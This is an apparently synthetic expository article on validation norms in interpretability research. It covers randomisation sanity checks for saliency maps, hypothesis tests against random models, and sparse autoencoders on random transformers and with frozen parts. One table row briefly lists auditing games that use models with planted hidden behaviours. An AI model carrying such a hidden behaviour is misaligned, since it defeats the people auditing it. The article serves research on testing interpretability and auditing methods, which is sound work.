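# Validation norms in interpretability research after overturned claims

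## What interpretability methods claim and what a validation norm is

Interpretability is the branch of machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside neural networks, the programs behind current image classifiers and chatbots. Engineers don't write the rules a network follows, but choose a training procedure that adjusts millions or billions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs match the training examples well enough. Nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer just by reading its weights, so researchers have built methods that produce explanations, such as pictures, scores, diagrams and labels. Several prominent explanations later turned out to be wrong, or right about less than first thought. Researchers responded by proposing validation norms, which are checks that a claim should pass before anyone believes it.

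### What the methods produce

Each layer of a network takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. When a language model, a network that predicts the next piece of text, processes "The cat sat on the", it computes a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers for every word at every layer. The weights stay fixed after training, while the activations change with each input.

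A saliency map is a picture or list of scores showing which parts of an input mattered to the output, according to the method that produced it. The simplest version uses the gradient, which measures how much the network's score for "bird", for example, would change if one pixel changed slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) points out that for a model as simple as $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the gradient is just the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$. For a photograph of a bird, a typical map highlights the bird's outline, and a viewer may conclude that the network recognised the bird by its shape.

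A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict some property from a network's activations. To test for parts of speech, they take sentences with every word labeled as a noun, verb and so on, record the activations $h$ for each word, and fit a simple formula $\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$ that predicts the label from $h$. If the probe predicts well on new sentences, the activations contain information about parts of speech.

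Ablation means replacing the activations of part of a network with a reference value, such as zero or an average over many inputs, to see what changes in the output. Activation patching takes the replacement from a run on a different input. A researcher might run a model on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" while substituting one layer's activations from a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of". Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of replacing a set of components $S$ as

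$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde{h}_S]}))$$

where $\tilde{h}_S$ stands for the replacement activations and $M$ is a single number that summarises the output, here the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If the substitution lowers that margin from 4 to 1, the effect is 3, and the researcher concludes that the layer carried information about which landmark the sentence named.

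A circuit is a subset of a network's components said to carry out a particular behaviour. The textbook example comes from a small two-layer language model that continues the sequence A B C A B with C. One component copies information about each letter to the position after it, so the position of C records that B came before it. At the final B, a later component uses this information to find C's position and predicts the letter there. Researchers judge a circuit by its faithfulness, which they measure by ablating everything outside it and checking how closely what remains reproduces the full model.

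Single units of a network often respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to label one at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i f_i, \qquad \text{with most } z_i = 0$$

Here $h$ is the list of $d$ activations, $b$ is a constant offset, each $f_i$ is a fixed direction (itself a list of $d$ numbers), and $z_i$ is the strength of dictionary entry $i$, called a latent, on this input. The dictionary has more entries than the list it describes, commonly four to eight times as many for a model's middle layers according to Barez and colleagues. The standard version of training minimises $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\sum_i |z_i|$, where the first term penalises a poor reconstruction $\hat{h}$ and the second penalises the use of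 many latents. The activations at the word "Paris" might come out as 3.1 times one direction plus 1.4 times another, and a researcher might read these directions as "places in France" and "capital cities". The researcher supplies these names, since the SAE outputs only numbers.

Dictionaries contain tens of thousands of latents or more, so researchers use language models to describe them. The model receives passages on which a latent was strongly active and proposes a description. An automated interpretability score then measures how well that description predicts when the latent is active. For example, a language model given only the description "colour words" should predict activity on "the blue door" and none on "the heavy door". The score rises with each correct prediction.

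### What kind of claim each method supports

A successful probe shows that a network's activations contain some information, but not that the network uses it, because activations can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses. Detecting the information is still enough for some purposes, such as a filter that flags dangerous requests.

Ablation, patching and circuit analysis can support the claim that a network uses a component, because the researcher changes something and the output changes as a result. Researchers also use saliency maps to claim that a network relies on particular parts of its input. However, a gradient map measures only sensitivity to small changes and doesn't show how the network processes the input.

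Labelling an SAE latent "colour words" involves two claims that are easily confused. The first is that the label correctly predicts when the latent is active, which an automated interpretability score measures directly. The second is that the network itself uses the latent as a unit of computation, rather than the latent being just one of many equally good ways to decompose the same activations. Even a perfect score does not show that the second claim is true.

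The remaining claim is that a tool is useful. For example, researchers can steer a model towards a topic by adding a latent's direction to its activations, or use a probe to catch bad outputs. A tool may work even if the explanation given for it is false, and not every correct explanation leads to a tool.

Much of the trouble in the field comes from using evidence for one of these claims to support another. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, calls this a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made, giving the example of a probe result presented as proof that the network computes the property. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, extend the criticism to methods that intervene, with the slogan "Validation is not identification." A patch that changes the output shows that the change had an effect. To conclude that the patched component is the mechanism,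 a researcher must also assume that the chosen components cover all the causal routes, that the patch did not activate a normally dormant route, and that the output measure captures the behaviour in question.

### The question behind a validation norm

A validation norm is a check that researchers expect a claim to pass before they believe it, whether or not most papers run it. A measurement counts as a check if it helps show what result the method would have given if the claim were false. If the result would have been the same, it is not evidence for the claim, however convincing it looks.

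Probability theory makes this exact. Write $C$ for the claim and $r$ for the method's report. Then

$$\frac{P(C \mid r)}{P(\text{not } C \mid r)} = \frac{P(r \mid C)}{P(r \mid \text{not } C)} \times \frac{P(C)}{P(\text{not } C)}$$

Suppose a method draws a convincing map for 95 of every 100 networks that have learned to recognise birds. If it also does so for 95 of every 100 networks that have learned nothing, the ratio of the two rates is 1, and a convincing map is no evidence that a network has learned to recognise birds. If it does so for only 5 of every 100 of these untrained networks, the ratio is 19. Papers usually report something like the first rate. Measuring the second takes a separate experiment, which a validation norm specifies.

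*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a neuroscience experiment. In 2009, Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. An analysis then in common use, which did not correct for the thousands of comparisons involved, found brain regions that seemed to respond. The position paper recommends a similar test for neural networks, which is to run the whole analysis on a system that cannot contain the mechanism and check whether it still produces an explanation.

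Controls are easier to make for artificial networks than for brains. Researchers can copy a network and replace its weights with random numbers, retrain it on shuffled labels, or take a snapshot from early in training, and each of these removes something different. They can also compare the original network with its controls in an ordinary statistical test. With $B$ randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value (the probability of a result at least this strong by chance) is $1/(B+1)$, so twenty copies are enough to get just below the customary 0.05.

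Randomising suits claims about what a network has learned, but other claims can be false in different ways and need different checks. The claim that a tool is useful is false, for practical purposes, if another tool does as well with fewer resources, so researchers can check it by comparing the two. To check the claim that a method finds the true mechanism, researchers can plant a known mechanism in a test model and see whether the method identifies it correctly.

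Some methods produce explanations that are hard to test. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates families of methods on whether their explanations are falsifiable. It gives SAEs and probes a "maybe", and it gives a no to attention, the practice of reading an explanation off the weights a model places on earlier words. These ratings are the paper's judgement, not a measurement, but the difficulty is real. A label such as "capital cities" has to predict something definite before any result can count against it.

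### Necessary and sufficient checks

A check is necessary for a claim if every true claim of that kind passes it, so failing it is grounds for rejecting the claim. A check is sufficient if no false claim passes it, so passing it establishes the claim. Almost every validation norm in interpretability is a necessary check rather than a sufficient one.

Adebayo and colleagues say this explicitly when they propose their tests for saliency maps. If someone assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, retrains the classifier on them and gets the same explanations as before, those explanations cannot have been about the relation between a scan and its correct diagnosis. A change in the explanations is much weaker evidence, since they can change with the labels and still be wrong. Whether failing the test disqualifies a method also depends on its purpose. An edge detector ignores the classifier entirely,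 so it can trace the edges in a photograph but cannot help debug the classifier.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls the removal of such false positives "a low bar", mainly because several incompatible explanations can pass the same check. Suppose a network gives the right answer whenever component A or component B is working. Ablating either one alone changes nothing, so each looks unused. Ablating everything except A also leaves the behaviour intact, so a circuit consisting only of A is perfectly faithful, and so is one consisting only of B. Neither circuit describes the network's rule, which is "A or B". Ablating both components at once would reveal the redundancy, but the number of combinations to try doubles with each added component.

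This literature also uses "necessary" and "sufficient" to describe components. Barez and colleagues call a component necessary for a behaviour if removing it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour on its own. In the example, A is sufficient for the behaviour but not necessary. Here the terms describe the component itself, whereas the necessity of a check concerns what a researcher can infer from its result.

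The table lists the main norms, each with the setback or gap that prompted it. SAEBench is a set of tests for SAEs, and AxBench is a benchmark that compares ways of steering models and detecting concepts in them.

| Norm | Setback or gap behind it | Question to answer | What a pass does not show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun on a randomised model | Some saliency maps ignored the weights | Does the result depend on training? | That the explanation is correct |
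| SAE with frozen random parts | SAEs gave readable latents for untrained models | Does the score depend on what the SAE learned? | That latents are the model's own units |
| Control task for a probe | Strong probes could memorise labels | Could the probe fit arbitrary labels too? | That the model uses the property |
| Comparison of ablations | Results shifted with the replacement value | Does the finding survive another value? | That no other circuit fits |
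| SAEBench | Proxy scores said little about use | Does the SAE help on practical tasks? | That the labels are true |
| AxBench | Steering lacked a common yardstick | Does the method beat prompting? | How the model works |
| Planted mechanism | Real models come without an answer key | Does the method find the known mechanism? | Success on mechanisms training produces |
| Model with a hidden behaviour | Auditors lacked realistic test cases | Can investigators uncover the behaviour? | Success on behaviours nobody planted |

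### Four degrees of adoption

A norm can be more or less binding. In the weakest case, someone has only proposed it. For example, Lin and Liu ask in a position paper that every paper making a causal claim name the assumptions behind it, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if the assumptions failed.

A norm is more established when guides recommend it. Barez and colleagues advise researchers who use probes to report control-task baselines and to keep the probe as simple as the question allows. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) includes rerunning a method on random models or scrambled labels in its auditing guidelines. Such advice is evidence of what experienced researchers think others should do, but only a count of papers can show whether papers follow it.

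The strongest degree of adoption is when reviewers require a check and papers without it do not get published. Lan and colleagues write that the field has developed without widely enforced standards. They ask for minimal guidelines, open to revision, rather than a rigid list, and warn that passing a checklist can give a study a false sense of rigour. The degree of adoption also affects how to interpret an overturned claim. If researchers never ran the relevant check, the failure is not evidence against the check, but if the claim passed it, the check was too weak for that claim.

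## Running the method on a randomised model

In the 2010s researchers invented many saliency methods and often judged the results by eye. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map, appealed to many of them because its maps show objects in crisp outline, while plain gradient maps tend to look like scattered dots. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues took a network that could recognise a junco, a small songbird, replaced its weights with random numbers and ran guided backpropagation again. The bird's outline hardly changed, although the network could no longer classify images.

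### How the two tests work

The weight test compares two maps of the same image, one from the trained network and one from a copy with random weights. Adebayo and colleagues ran it in two ways. In the cascading version, they randomised the layer nearest the output, drew the map, then randomised the next layer down as well, and continued until every layer was random. This took 17 steps for Inception v3, a large image classifier. In the other version, they randomised a single layer and kept the trained weights in the rest, which shows whether a map depends on that layer.

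In the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a picture of a 3 might carry the label 7, and trained a new network until it gave the shuffled label for more than 95% of them. The shuffled labels have no relation to the images, so a network can do this only by memorising. On new images it does no better than guessing. The researchers then drew maps of the same images from this network and from one that had learned the true labels.

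The researchers used four measures to decide whether two maps were the same. The first two use Spearman rank correlation, which sorts the pixels of each map by score and compares the two orders, giving 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. One uses the original scores and the other uses their absolute values. The third measure, the structural similarity index, compares local patterns of brightness and contrast, and the fourth compares the directions of the edges in the two maps. The researchers note that there is no settled measure of what a human viewer would call similar.

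### Which methods passed

The table gives the results of the weight test.

| Method | How it makes the map | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Measures how much the class score changes with each pixel | Map changes |
| GradCAM | Adds up the activation maps of the last convolutional layer, weighted by their gradients | Map changes |
| Gradient times input | Multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value | Outline stays, signs scramble |
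| Integrated gradients | Averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies by the pixel values | Outline stays, signs scramble |
| Guided backpropagation | Computes the gradient layer by layer and sets negative values to zero on the way | Almost no change |
| Guided GradCAM | Multiplies a GradCAM map by a guided backpropagation map | Almost no change |

In the label test, the gradient maps changed substantially, as did the maps from SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Guided backpropagation did slightly better than in the weight test, since its maps differed between the two networks. But for the network that had memorised random labels, it still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence for the answer, so an analyst who saw only that map would have had no reason to doubt it.

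Integrated gradients passed or failed depending on the measure. The bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of Inception v3 had been randomised, and the three measures that ignore signs or compare shapes stayed high. The rank correlation that includes signs fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. A positive score means that a pixel raises the class score and a negative score means that it lowers it, so the random network's map kept the bird's shape but no longer showed which pixels counted for or against the class. Papers often display the absolute value of a map, which removes the signs and hides this failure.

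### Why a random network still draws outlines

Gradient times input and integrated gradients keep the outline of the input on a randomised model because they multiply by the image. Suppose four neighbouring pixels have the values 0, 0, 5 and 4, where the zeros are black background and the other two belong to a digit. One random network might have gradients of 0.3, −1.1, 0.8 and −0.5 at these pixels, and another −0.7, 0.2, −0.4 and 1.0. The products are (0, 0, 4, −2) and (0, 0, −2, 4). The signs differ, but both maps are zero on the background and nonzero on the digit, as they would be with any other random gradients. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed this by multiplying images by random vectors, and found that the structure of the input dominates the result, especially in images that are mostly black.

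Convolution accounts for more of the effect. A convolutional layer slides one small filter over the whole image, and the researchers worked out the gradient for the simplest network of this kind, which applies a single 3×3 filter $w$, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{l=-1}^{1} a_{i+k,\,j+l}\, w_{kl}$$

Here $a$ is 1 at positions where the filter's result is positive and 0 elsewhere. In an even patch of sky the filter gives the same result everywhere, so all nine values of $a$ agree and every pixel gets the same gradient. Where the sky meets a wing, some values are 1 and others 0, so the gradient changes and the edge shows up in the map. This argument holds whether or not $w$ has been trained. The researchers suggest, without proving it, that something similar happens in deep networks.

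Their side-by-side comparison supports the suggestion. An ordinary edge detector produced pictures strikingly similar to those of guided backpropagation and its variants.

### Whether the choice of images decides the result

The test has a weakness with simple images. Each image in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, contains one digit and nothing else. A correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit, but a random network may well respond to the digit too, because there is nothing else to respond to. We can then learn little about the method from the similarity of the two maps. Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that this confounds the original experiments, and that photographs with one centred object may have the same problem.

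They put the argument in terms of causes. The task affects which network training produces, and it also affects which images researchers use for the test, so a comparison on one task mixes the effect of the network with the effect of the images. The remedy in causal inference is to compute the difference within each task and average over tasks:

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\,\Pr(T = t \mid X = x)$$

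$S(x; M_t)$ is the map of image $x$ for a network trained on task $t$, and $S(x; M')$ is the map for a random network. The original test corresponds to using only ordinary tasks in this sum.

Yona and Greenfeld then designed tasks for which a trained network should attend to something a random network would not. In the first, they erased the bottom half of half the MNIST digits and trained a network to tell damaged digits from whole ones. In the second, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digits and trained one network to name the added shape and another to name the digit, each to 99% accuracy. In the third, they pasted pairs of small photographs together, for example an espresso beside a baboon, and trained a network to name the object that belonged to a particular group of five classes, with about 77% accuracy. On all three tasks, the maps from guided backpropagation and from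 the plain gradient differed clearly from those of a random network, and in the tasks with two objects they highlighted the object the network was trained to name.

These experiments show that guided backpropagation depends on the weights in some situations, contrary to what some readers of the 2018 result had concluded. However, the evidence consists mainly of example maps compared by eye, which is the practice the test was meant to replace. The result also doesn't help with debugging an ordinary photo classifier, where the maps for trained and random networks still look alike. The stronger part of the criticism is that, when tasks can be chosen freely, a method fails the revised criterion only if it ignores the network on all of them, and hardly any method does. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the check may be too weak to rank methods, and recommend comparing them on specific tasks with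 a known answer.

In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) ran the checks on text classifiers and found that the conclusions for images did not carry over directly. They attributed the similarity between maps from trained and randomised models to multiplication by the input, which copies the input's pattern into the map whatever the weights are. They also found that replacing some of a network's sharp-cornered functions with smooth ones made the maps more reliable on a measure of how well they predict changes in the output. So a map can be poor because of the network's architecture as well as the method.

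Later papers criticised the weight test itself. Alexander Binder and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, pointed out that a map made of unstructured noise passes easily, because noise never resembles the original map. They also showed that randomising from the top leaves the lower layers' activations in place. Channels with large activations are then likely to keep contributing strongly to the output, so even a faithful map should change only partly. Anna Hedström and colleagues (2024) proposed two repairs in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. The first averages maps over several noisy copies of the input before comparing them, which reduces the advantage of noisy methods. The second replaces the similarity measures with a check of whether the map becomes more complex, meaning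 more disordered, once all the weights are random. Both keep the original principle that an explanation should depend on the network it explains.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Automated interpretability scores for SAEs had a similar problem to saliency maps, since high scores looked like evidence that an SAE had found what a model had learned. In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the weight test on them. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and compared these versions of each model:

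- the trained model
- a copy in which every weight matrix consists of random numbers with the same mean and variance as the original
- a copy with the same random weights but the trained embeddings, the tables that turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into numbers and back
- the model as it stood before its first training step, which Pythia's developers had published
- a control, in which the trained model receives fresh random numbers at every position in place of the token's embedding, so that the same word never looks the same twice

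For each version, the researchers trained SAEs at several layers on 100 million tokens of text. The SAEs had 64 times as many latents as the layer had activations, and at most 32 latents could be active at once. The researchers drew 100 latents at random from each SAE, and Llama 3.1 70B wrote a description of each. They then gave the same model passages with certain tokens marked, and it predicted from the description alone whether those were the tokens that activated the latent. The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that the model rates a correct marking above an incorrect one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

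In the largest model, the curves for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The same was true for a second version of the scoring task. On standard measures of how well an SAE reconstructs activations, the trained and random versions were also closer to each other than either was to the control. The pattern held when the researchers repeated parts of the experiment with a billion tokens of training text, with larger and smaller dictionaries, and with other limits on the number of active latents.

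The random versions of the 70-million-weight model scored relatively low, but the gap between random and trained versions narrowed as the models grew. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found in 2023 that the score separated a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, which Heap and colleagues consider consistent with their own results. Running the check only on a small model could therefore give false confidence in the score.

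A further experiment on the one-billion-weight model suggests that the score is insensitive to the quality of the SAE as well as to training. The researchers trained a deliberately poor SAE, with a dictionary only twice as large as the layer and at most four active latents. It was clearly worse on measures of reconstruction, but its automated interpretability scores were about the same as before.

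### What separated trained from random models

Heap and colleagues expected SAEs to find simple features in random models and more abstract ones in trained models, and looked for a measure that would show the difference. They chose the entropy of the tokens on which a latent is active. If $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

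A latent that responds only to "Stark" has $p = 1$ for that token and an entropy of 0, while one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of $\log 8$. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer as latents came to respond to varied words with something in common. In the random models, it was usually lower and did not rise in this way. The control had high entropy throughout because its latents did not respond consistently to any token.

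Entropy therefore separates abstract latents from meaningless ones only in combination with the score. In the random models, the score fell as entropy rose, because descriptions worked only for latents tied to one or a few tokens. The trained model also had latents with high entropy and high scores, which responded to many different tokens and still fit their descriptions. The table gives the paper's entropy and score for individual example latents from the 6.9-billion-weight model.

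| Version and layer | What the latent responds to | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, layer 0 | The fragment "Kre" in names such as Kreber | 0.009 | 0.961 |
| Trained, layer 4 | The word "black" | 0.096 | 0.993 |
| Trained, layer 16 | Numbers used as identifiers, as in addresses | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained, layer 20 | The opening parts of surnames | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Trained, layer 28 | General nouns in formal or technical text | 0.484 | 0.625 |
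| Control, layer 0 | No clear pattern | 0.556 | 0.503 |

The description in the first row contains a mistake, despite scoring 0.961. The language model described that latent as responding to words starting with "Re" that suggest repetition, return or renewal. Kreber is a surname unrelated to returning, but the description was still good enough to pick out the right fragments. In a random model, another latent was most active on the piece "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark". The language model described it as responding to individuals or entities with authority over something. Descriptions like these can make a latent seem to represent an abstract concept when it only detects a string of letters.

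Some measures of an SAE are not useful for comparing a trained model with a randomised one. A common measure replaces the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and records how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. This measure is uninformative for a randomised model, which cannot predict text even with its original activations. The weight randomisation test suits measures of readability and fit, but measuring how well an explanation preserves a behaviour requires a model that has that behaviour.

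The claim narrowed between versions of the paper. The first, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, concluded that latents from random and trained models were "approximately equally interpretable". The later version, for the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, concludes instead that common interpretability measures often fail to tell the two kinds of model apart. It accepts that some latents of trained models clearly come from learned computation. The new title is still a little stronger than the text, given the gap in the smallest models.

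### What a score that survives randomisation still shows

A score that is equally high for a random model is worthless as evidence about what training produced, but it can still support other claims. For example, if a latent in a random model responds to "Stark", a description that says so is true.

Text has structure before any network processes it. Most words are rare, so only a few of the possible words and topics are present at any point in a passage. If each token always starts from the same list of numbers, even a random one, random layers turn it into a fairly consistent pattern, which an SAE can find. Heap and colleagues consider two explanations, that random networks preserve the sparse structure of their input or that they add to it. They tested both on artificial data with 512 known features compressed into 256 numbers and about five features active at a time. As expected, SAEs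 represented this data much more easily than unstructured random data. After a small random network had processed both datasets, the difference almost vanished, and the outputs were fairly sparse either way. Word vectors also became easier for an SAE to represent after passing through a random network. These results favour the second explanation, though the researchers leave the question open for full-sized transformers.

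In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Ziqian Zhong and Jacob Andreas (2024) froze the inner weights of transformers at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings. The models could do several algorithmic tasks, such as modular arithmetic and checking that parentheses balance. So a method that finds structure in a random transformer may be detecting real structure that training could use. Heap and colleagues point out that the random models in the SAE experiment are different, because nobody trained embeddings to work with their random layers.

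The kind of data matters too. In transformers that process chess games, Adam Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest this is because useful chess concepts, such as a knight fork, need not be rare or tied to a single symbol in the way word meanings often are. If they are right, the check is hardest to pass on ordinary text, because the input already contains much of what an interpreter would want to find.

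Passing the check can also be weak evidence, depending on how the model was randomised. In the SAE experiment, models with re-randomised weights resembled the trained models more closely than models from before the first training step did. The researchers think this is because re-randomising preserved the overall size of the trained weights, whereas weights at the start of training may have quite different sizes. In that case, a measure that responded only to weight size would distinguish a trained model from its starting point and appear to pass. A better baseline changes only the property the claim is about.

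### Turning the comparison into a hypothesis test

Side-by-side curves leave the reader to decide how much overlap is too much. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Maxime Méloux and colleagues treat an explanation as an estimate that a method makes from limited data, and test it against an explicit null hypothesis, the statement that the finding comes from random computation. The researcher picks a statistic $T$, such as a probe's accuracy or the faithfulness of a circuit, computes it for the trained model, and then runs the entire method again on $B$ random models. The p-value is

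$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T_{\text{trained}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where the count is the number of random models that did at least as well. If a probe reaches 80% accuracy on the trained model and seven of 100 random models match it, then $\hat{p} = 8/101$, or about 0.08, and the finding is not significant at the usual 5% level. If the null hypothesis is true, the test reports a discovery at that level no more than 5% of the time, however many random models the researcher uses. A small number only makes it harder to detect a real difference.

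Méloux and colleagues ran the test on three kinds of probe, with 100 random models each. They trained one kind on the layers of BERT, an earlier language model, to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. Probes on every layer did far better than random guessing, but none differed significantly from probes on the random models, although the later layers showed a growing advantage. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random models. In both cases, the comparison with guessing had credited the trained layers with information that the words themselves carry.

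The third experiment tested the well-known claim that language models contain a map of the world. Probes can predict a place's latitude and longitude from a model's activations on its name, and researchers have taken this as a sign that the model has learned a representation of space. Méloux and colleagues repeated one of these experiments on the 160-million-weight Pythia model, randomising the layers but keeping the trained embeddings. The probe's $R^2$, the share of the variation in the coordinates that it accounts for, was already about 0.45 on the embeddings alone. Random layers lowered it to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers raised it slightly instead, and by the final layers the trained model scored about 25 standard deviations above the models with random layers.

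That large figure reflects how reliable the difference is, not how big it is, because the random models vary so little that even a modest gain is easy to distinguish from chance. The experiment supports the claim that the layers add something to the model's representation of space, but it also shows that much of the geographic information that can be read from the model comes from the embeddings. Training also produced the embeddings, so the experiment does not show that this information arises without training. Measuring the full contribution of training would require randomising the embeddings too.

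For this reason the proposal includes several null models. Besides shuffling labels and using snapshots from earlier in training, researchers can randomise one block of layers to test whether a finding depends on it, or randomly rotate one layer's activations, which preserves the distances between them but scrambles what each number represents. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* asks researchers to report which null they used. Readers need this information to interpret a significant result, which may disappear against a different null.

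Several of these checks take almost no compute, because randomly rotating activations doesn't require running the model again. SAEs take much more, because each random model needs its own. Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one high-end graphics processor for each version of their largest model, even with SAEs at only every fourth layer. A test with 20 random copies would take about 1,400 hours. This may be why their paper compares a few random versions instead of computing p-values, and repeats its measurements over five random seeds only for the smallest model.

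### Who has run the check since 2025

Other papers have also run the check on methods that claim to find mechanisms. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites earlier work by Méloux and colleagues, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), which searched toy networks exhaustively for circuits. They found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, and found explanations in random networks too. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues studied causal abstraction, which matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm. They proved that existing methods of this kind can in general produce such a match for a random network. Other researchers have randomised the SAE instead of the model, freezing some of the SAE's parts at random values.

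In these cases the random model reveals a different fault from the one in guided backpropagation, which produced the same picture because it made too little use of the weights. A method that searches through a huge number of possible circuits or matches uses the weights heavily, but finds an explanation even in a random network because some candidate will fit almost anything. The test detects both faults, but they need different remedies. A map that ignores the weights has to be computed differently, while a search that fits anything needs fewer candidates or more demanding experiments to distinguish them.

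The check catches the failure that prompted it, since one run on a random copy would have warned users of guided backpropagation. For SAEs, it showed that a widely used score could not support the claims people based on it, and the search for something better produced the entropy measure. It does not catch a mistake like the label for "Kre", where the latent belongs to a trained model and the score is high, but the description is wrong.

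## Sparse autoencoders with frozen random parts

Besides running a method on a random transformer, researchers can train an SAE on the activations of a trained language model with one part of the SAE frozen at its random initial values. If this SAE scores as well as a normal one, the score is no evidence that the normal SAE learned anything useful in that part. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues) proposed this check in February 2026 and was later revised.

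Heap and colleagues used random transformers to test whether scores depend on the model's training. The frozen SAE control uses a trained model and tests whether the SAE found the model's own units, or whether a large enough set of random directions would have scored as well.

### Three ways to stop an SAE from learning

An SAE has two halves. The decoder is the dictionary of directions $f_i$, and the encoder computes the strengths $z_i$ from the activations:

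$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}})$$

where $\sigma$ sets most of the strengths to zero. The encoder therefore determines which passages activate a latent, and the direction $f_i$ determines what the latent contributes to the reconstruction. Normal training adjusts both. Korznikov and colleagues restricted them in three ways:

| Baseline | What stays random | What still learns |
|---|---|---|
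| Frozen decoder | The directions $f_i$ | The encoder |
| Frozen encoder | The encoder's weights | The decoder and the threshold at which each latent switches on |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Each $f_i$ must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | The encoder, and the directions within that limit |

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching a normal SAE train. After 5% of training, its explained variance was already 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most of its directions had barely moved. The researchers suspected that SAEs learn mostly by making small adjustments to random directions, which is known as lazy training.

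The experiments used layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, which has 32. The dictionaries had 32 times as many latents as the layer had activation dimensions, or 73,728 for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The researchers trained each SAE on 500 million tokens of web text and allowed an average of 80, 115, 160, 225 or 320 latents to be active at once. They ran the detailed comparison at 160 active latents, with three random seeds, on two popular designs. JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, and BatchTopK keeps only the strongest activations across a batch of inputs.

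### How the frozen versions scored

The researchers compared the SAEs on four measures that other papers had treated as signs of quality. For reconstruction they used explained variance,

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat{h}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h - \mathbb{E}[h]\|^2}$$

which is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one no better than always guessing the average. For interpretability, they drew 200 latents at random and had GPT-4o-mini describe each one. A second copy of GPT-4o-mini then used the description to sort 100 passages into those that activated the latent and those that didn't. Half of the passages did, so guessing scores 0.5.

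Sparse probing measures how well a single latent can classify text by a property such as language or profession. Random guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing measures whether changing a few latents alters one fact and leaves others alone. For example, the researchers replace some latent values at the word "Paris" with the values from "Tokyo". In a clean edit, the model places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The score averages how well the edit changes the target fact and how well it preserves the others.

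The table gives the results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma with 160 active latents.

| Version | Reconstruction | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

According to the abstract, the baselines match trained SAEs in interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). These scores come from two baselines, neither of which matched the trained SAEs on all three measures. The soft-frozen decoder produced the interpretability score, given as 0.88 in the body of the paper, and the causal editing score, but it scored 0.66 on sparse probing. The frozen decoder produced the sparse probing score but scored 0.55 on causal editing. The soft-frozen decoder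 also had the best reconstruction among the baselines, at 0.79 against 0.85 for trained SAEs.

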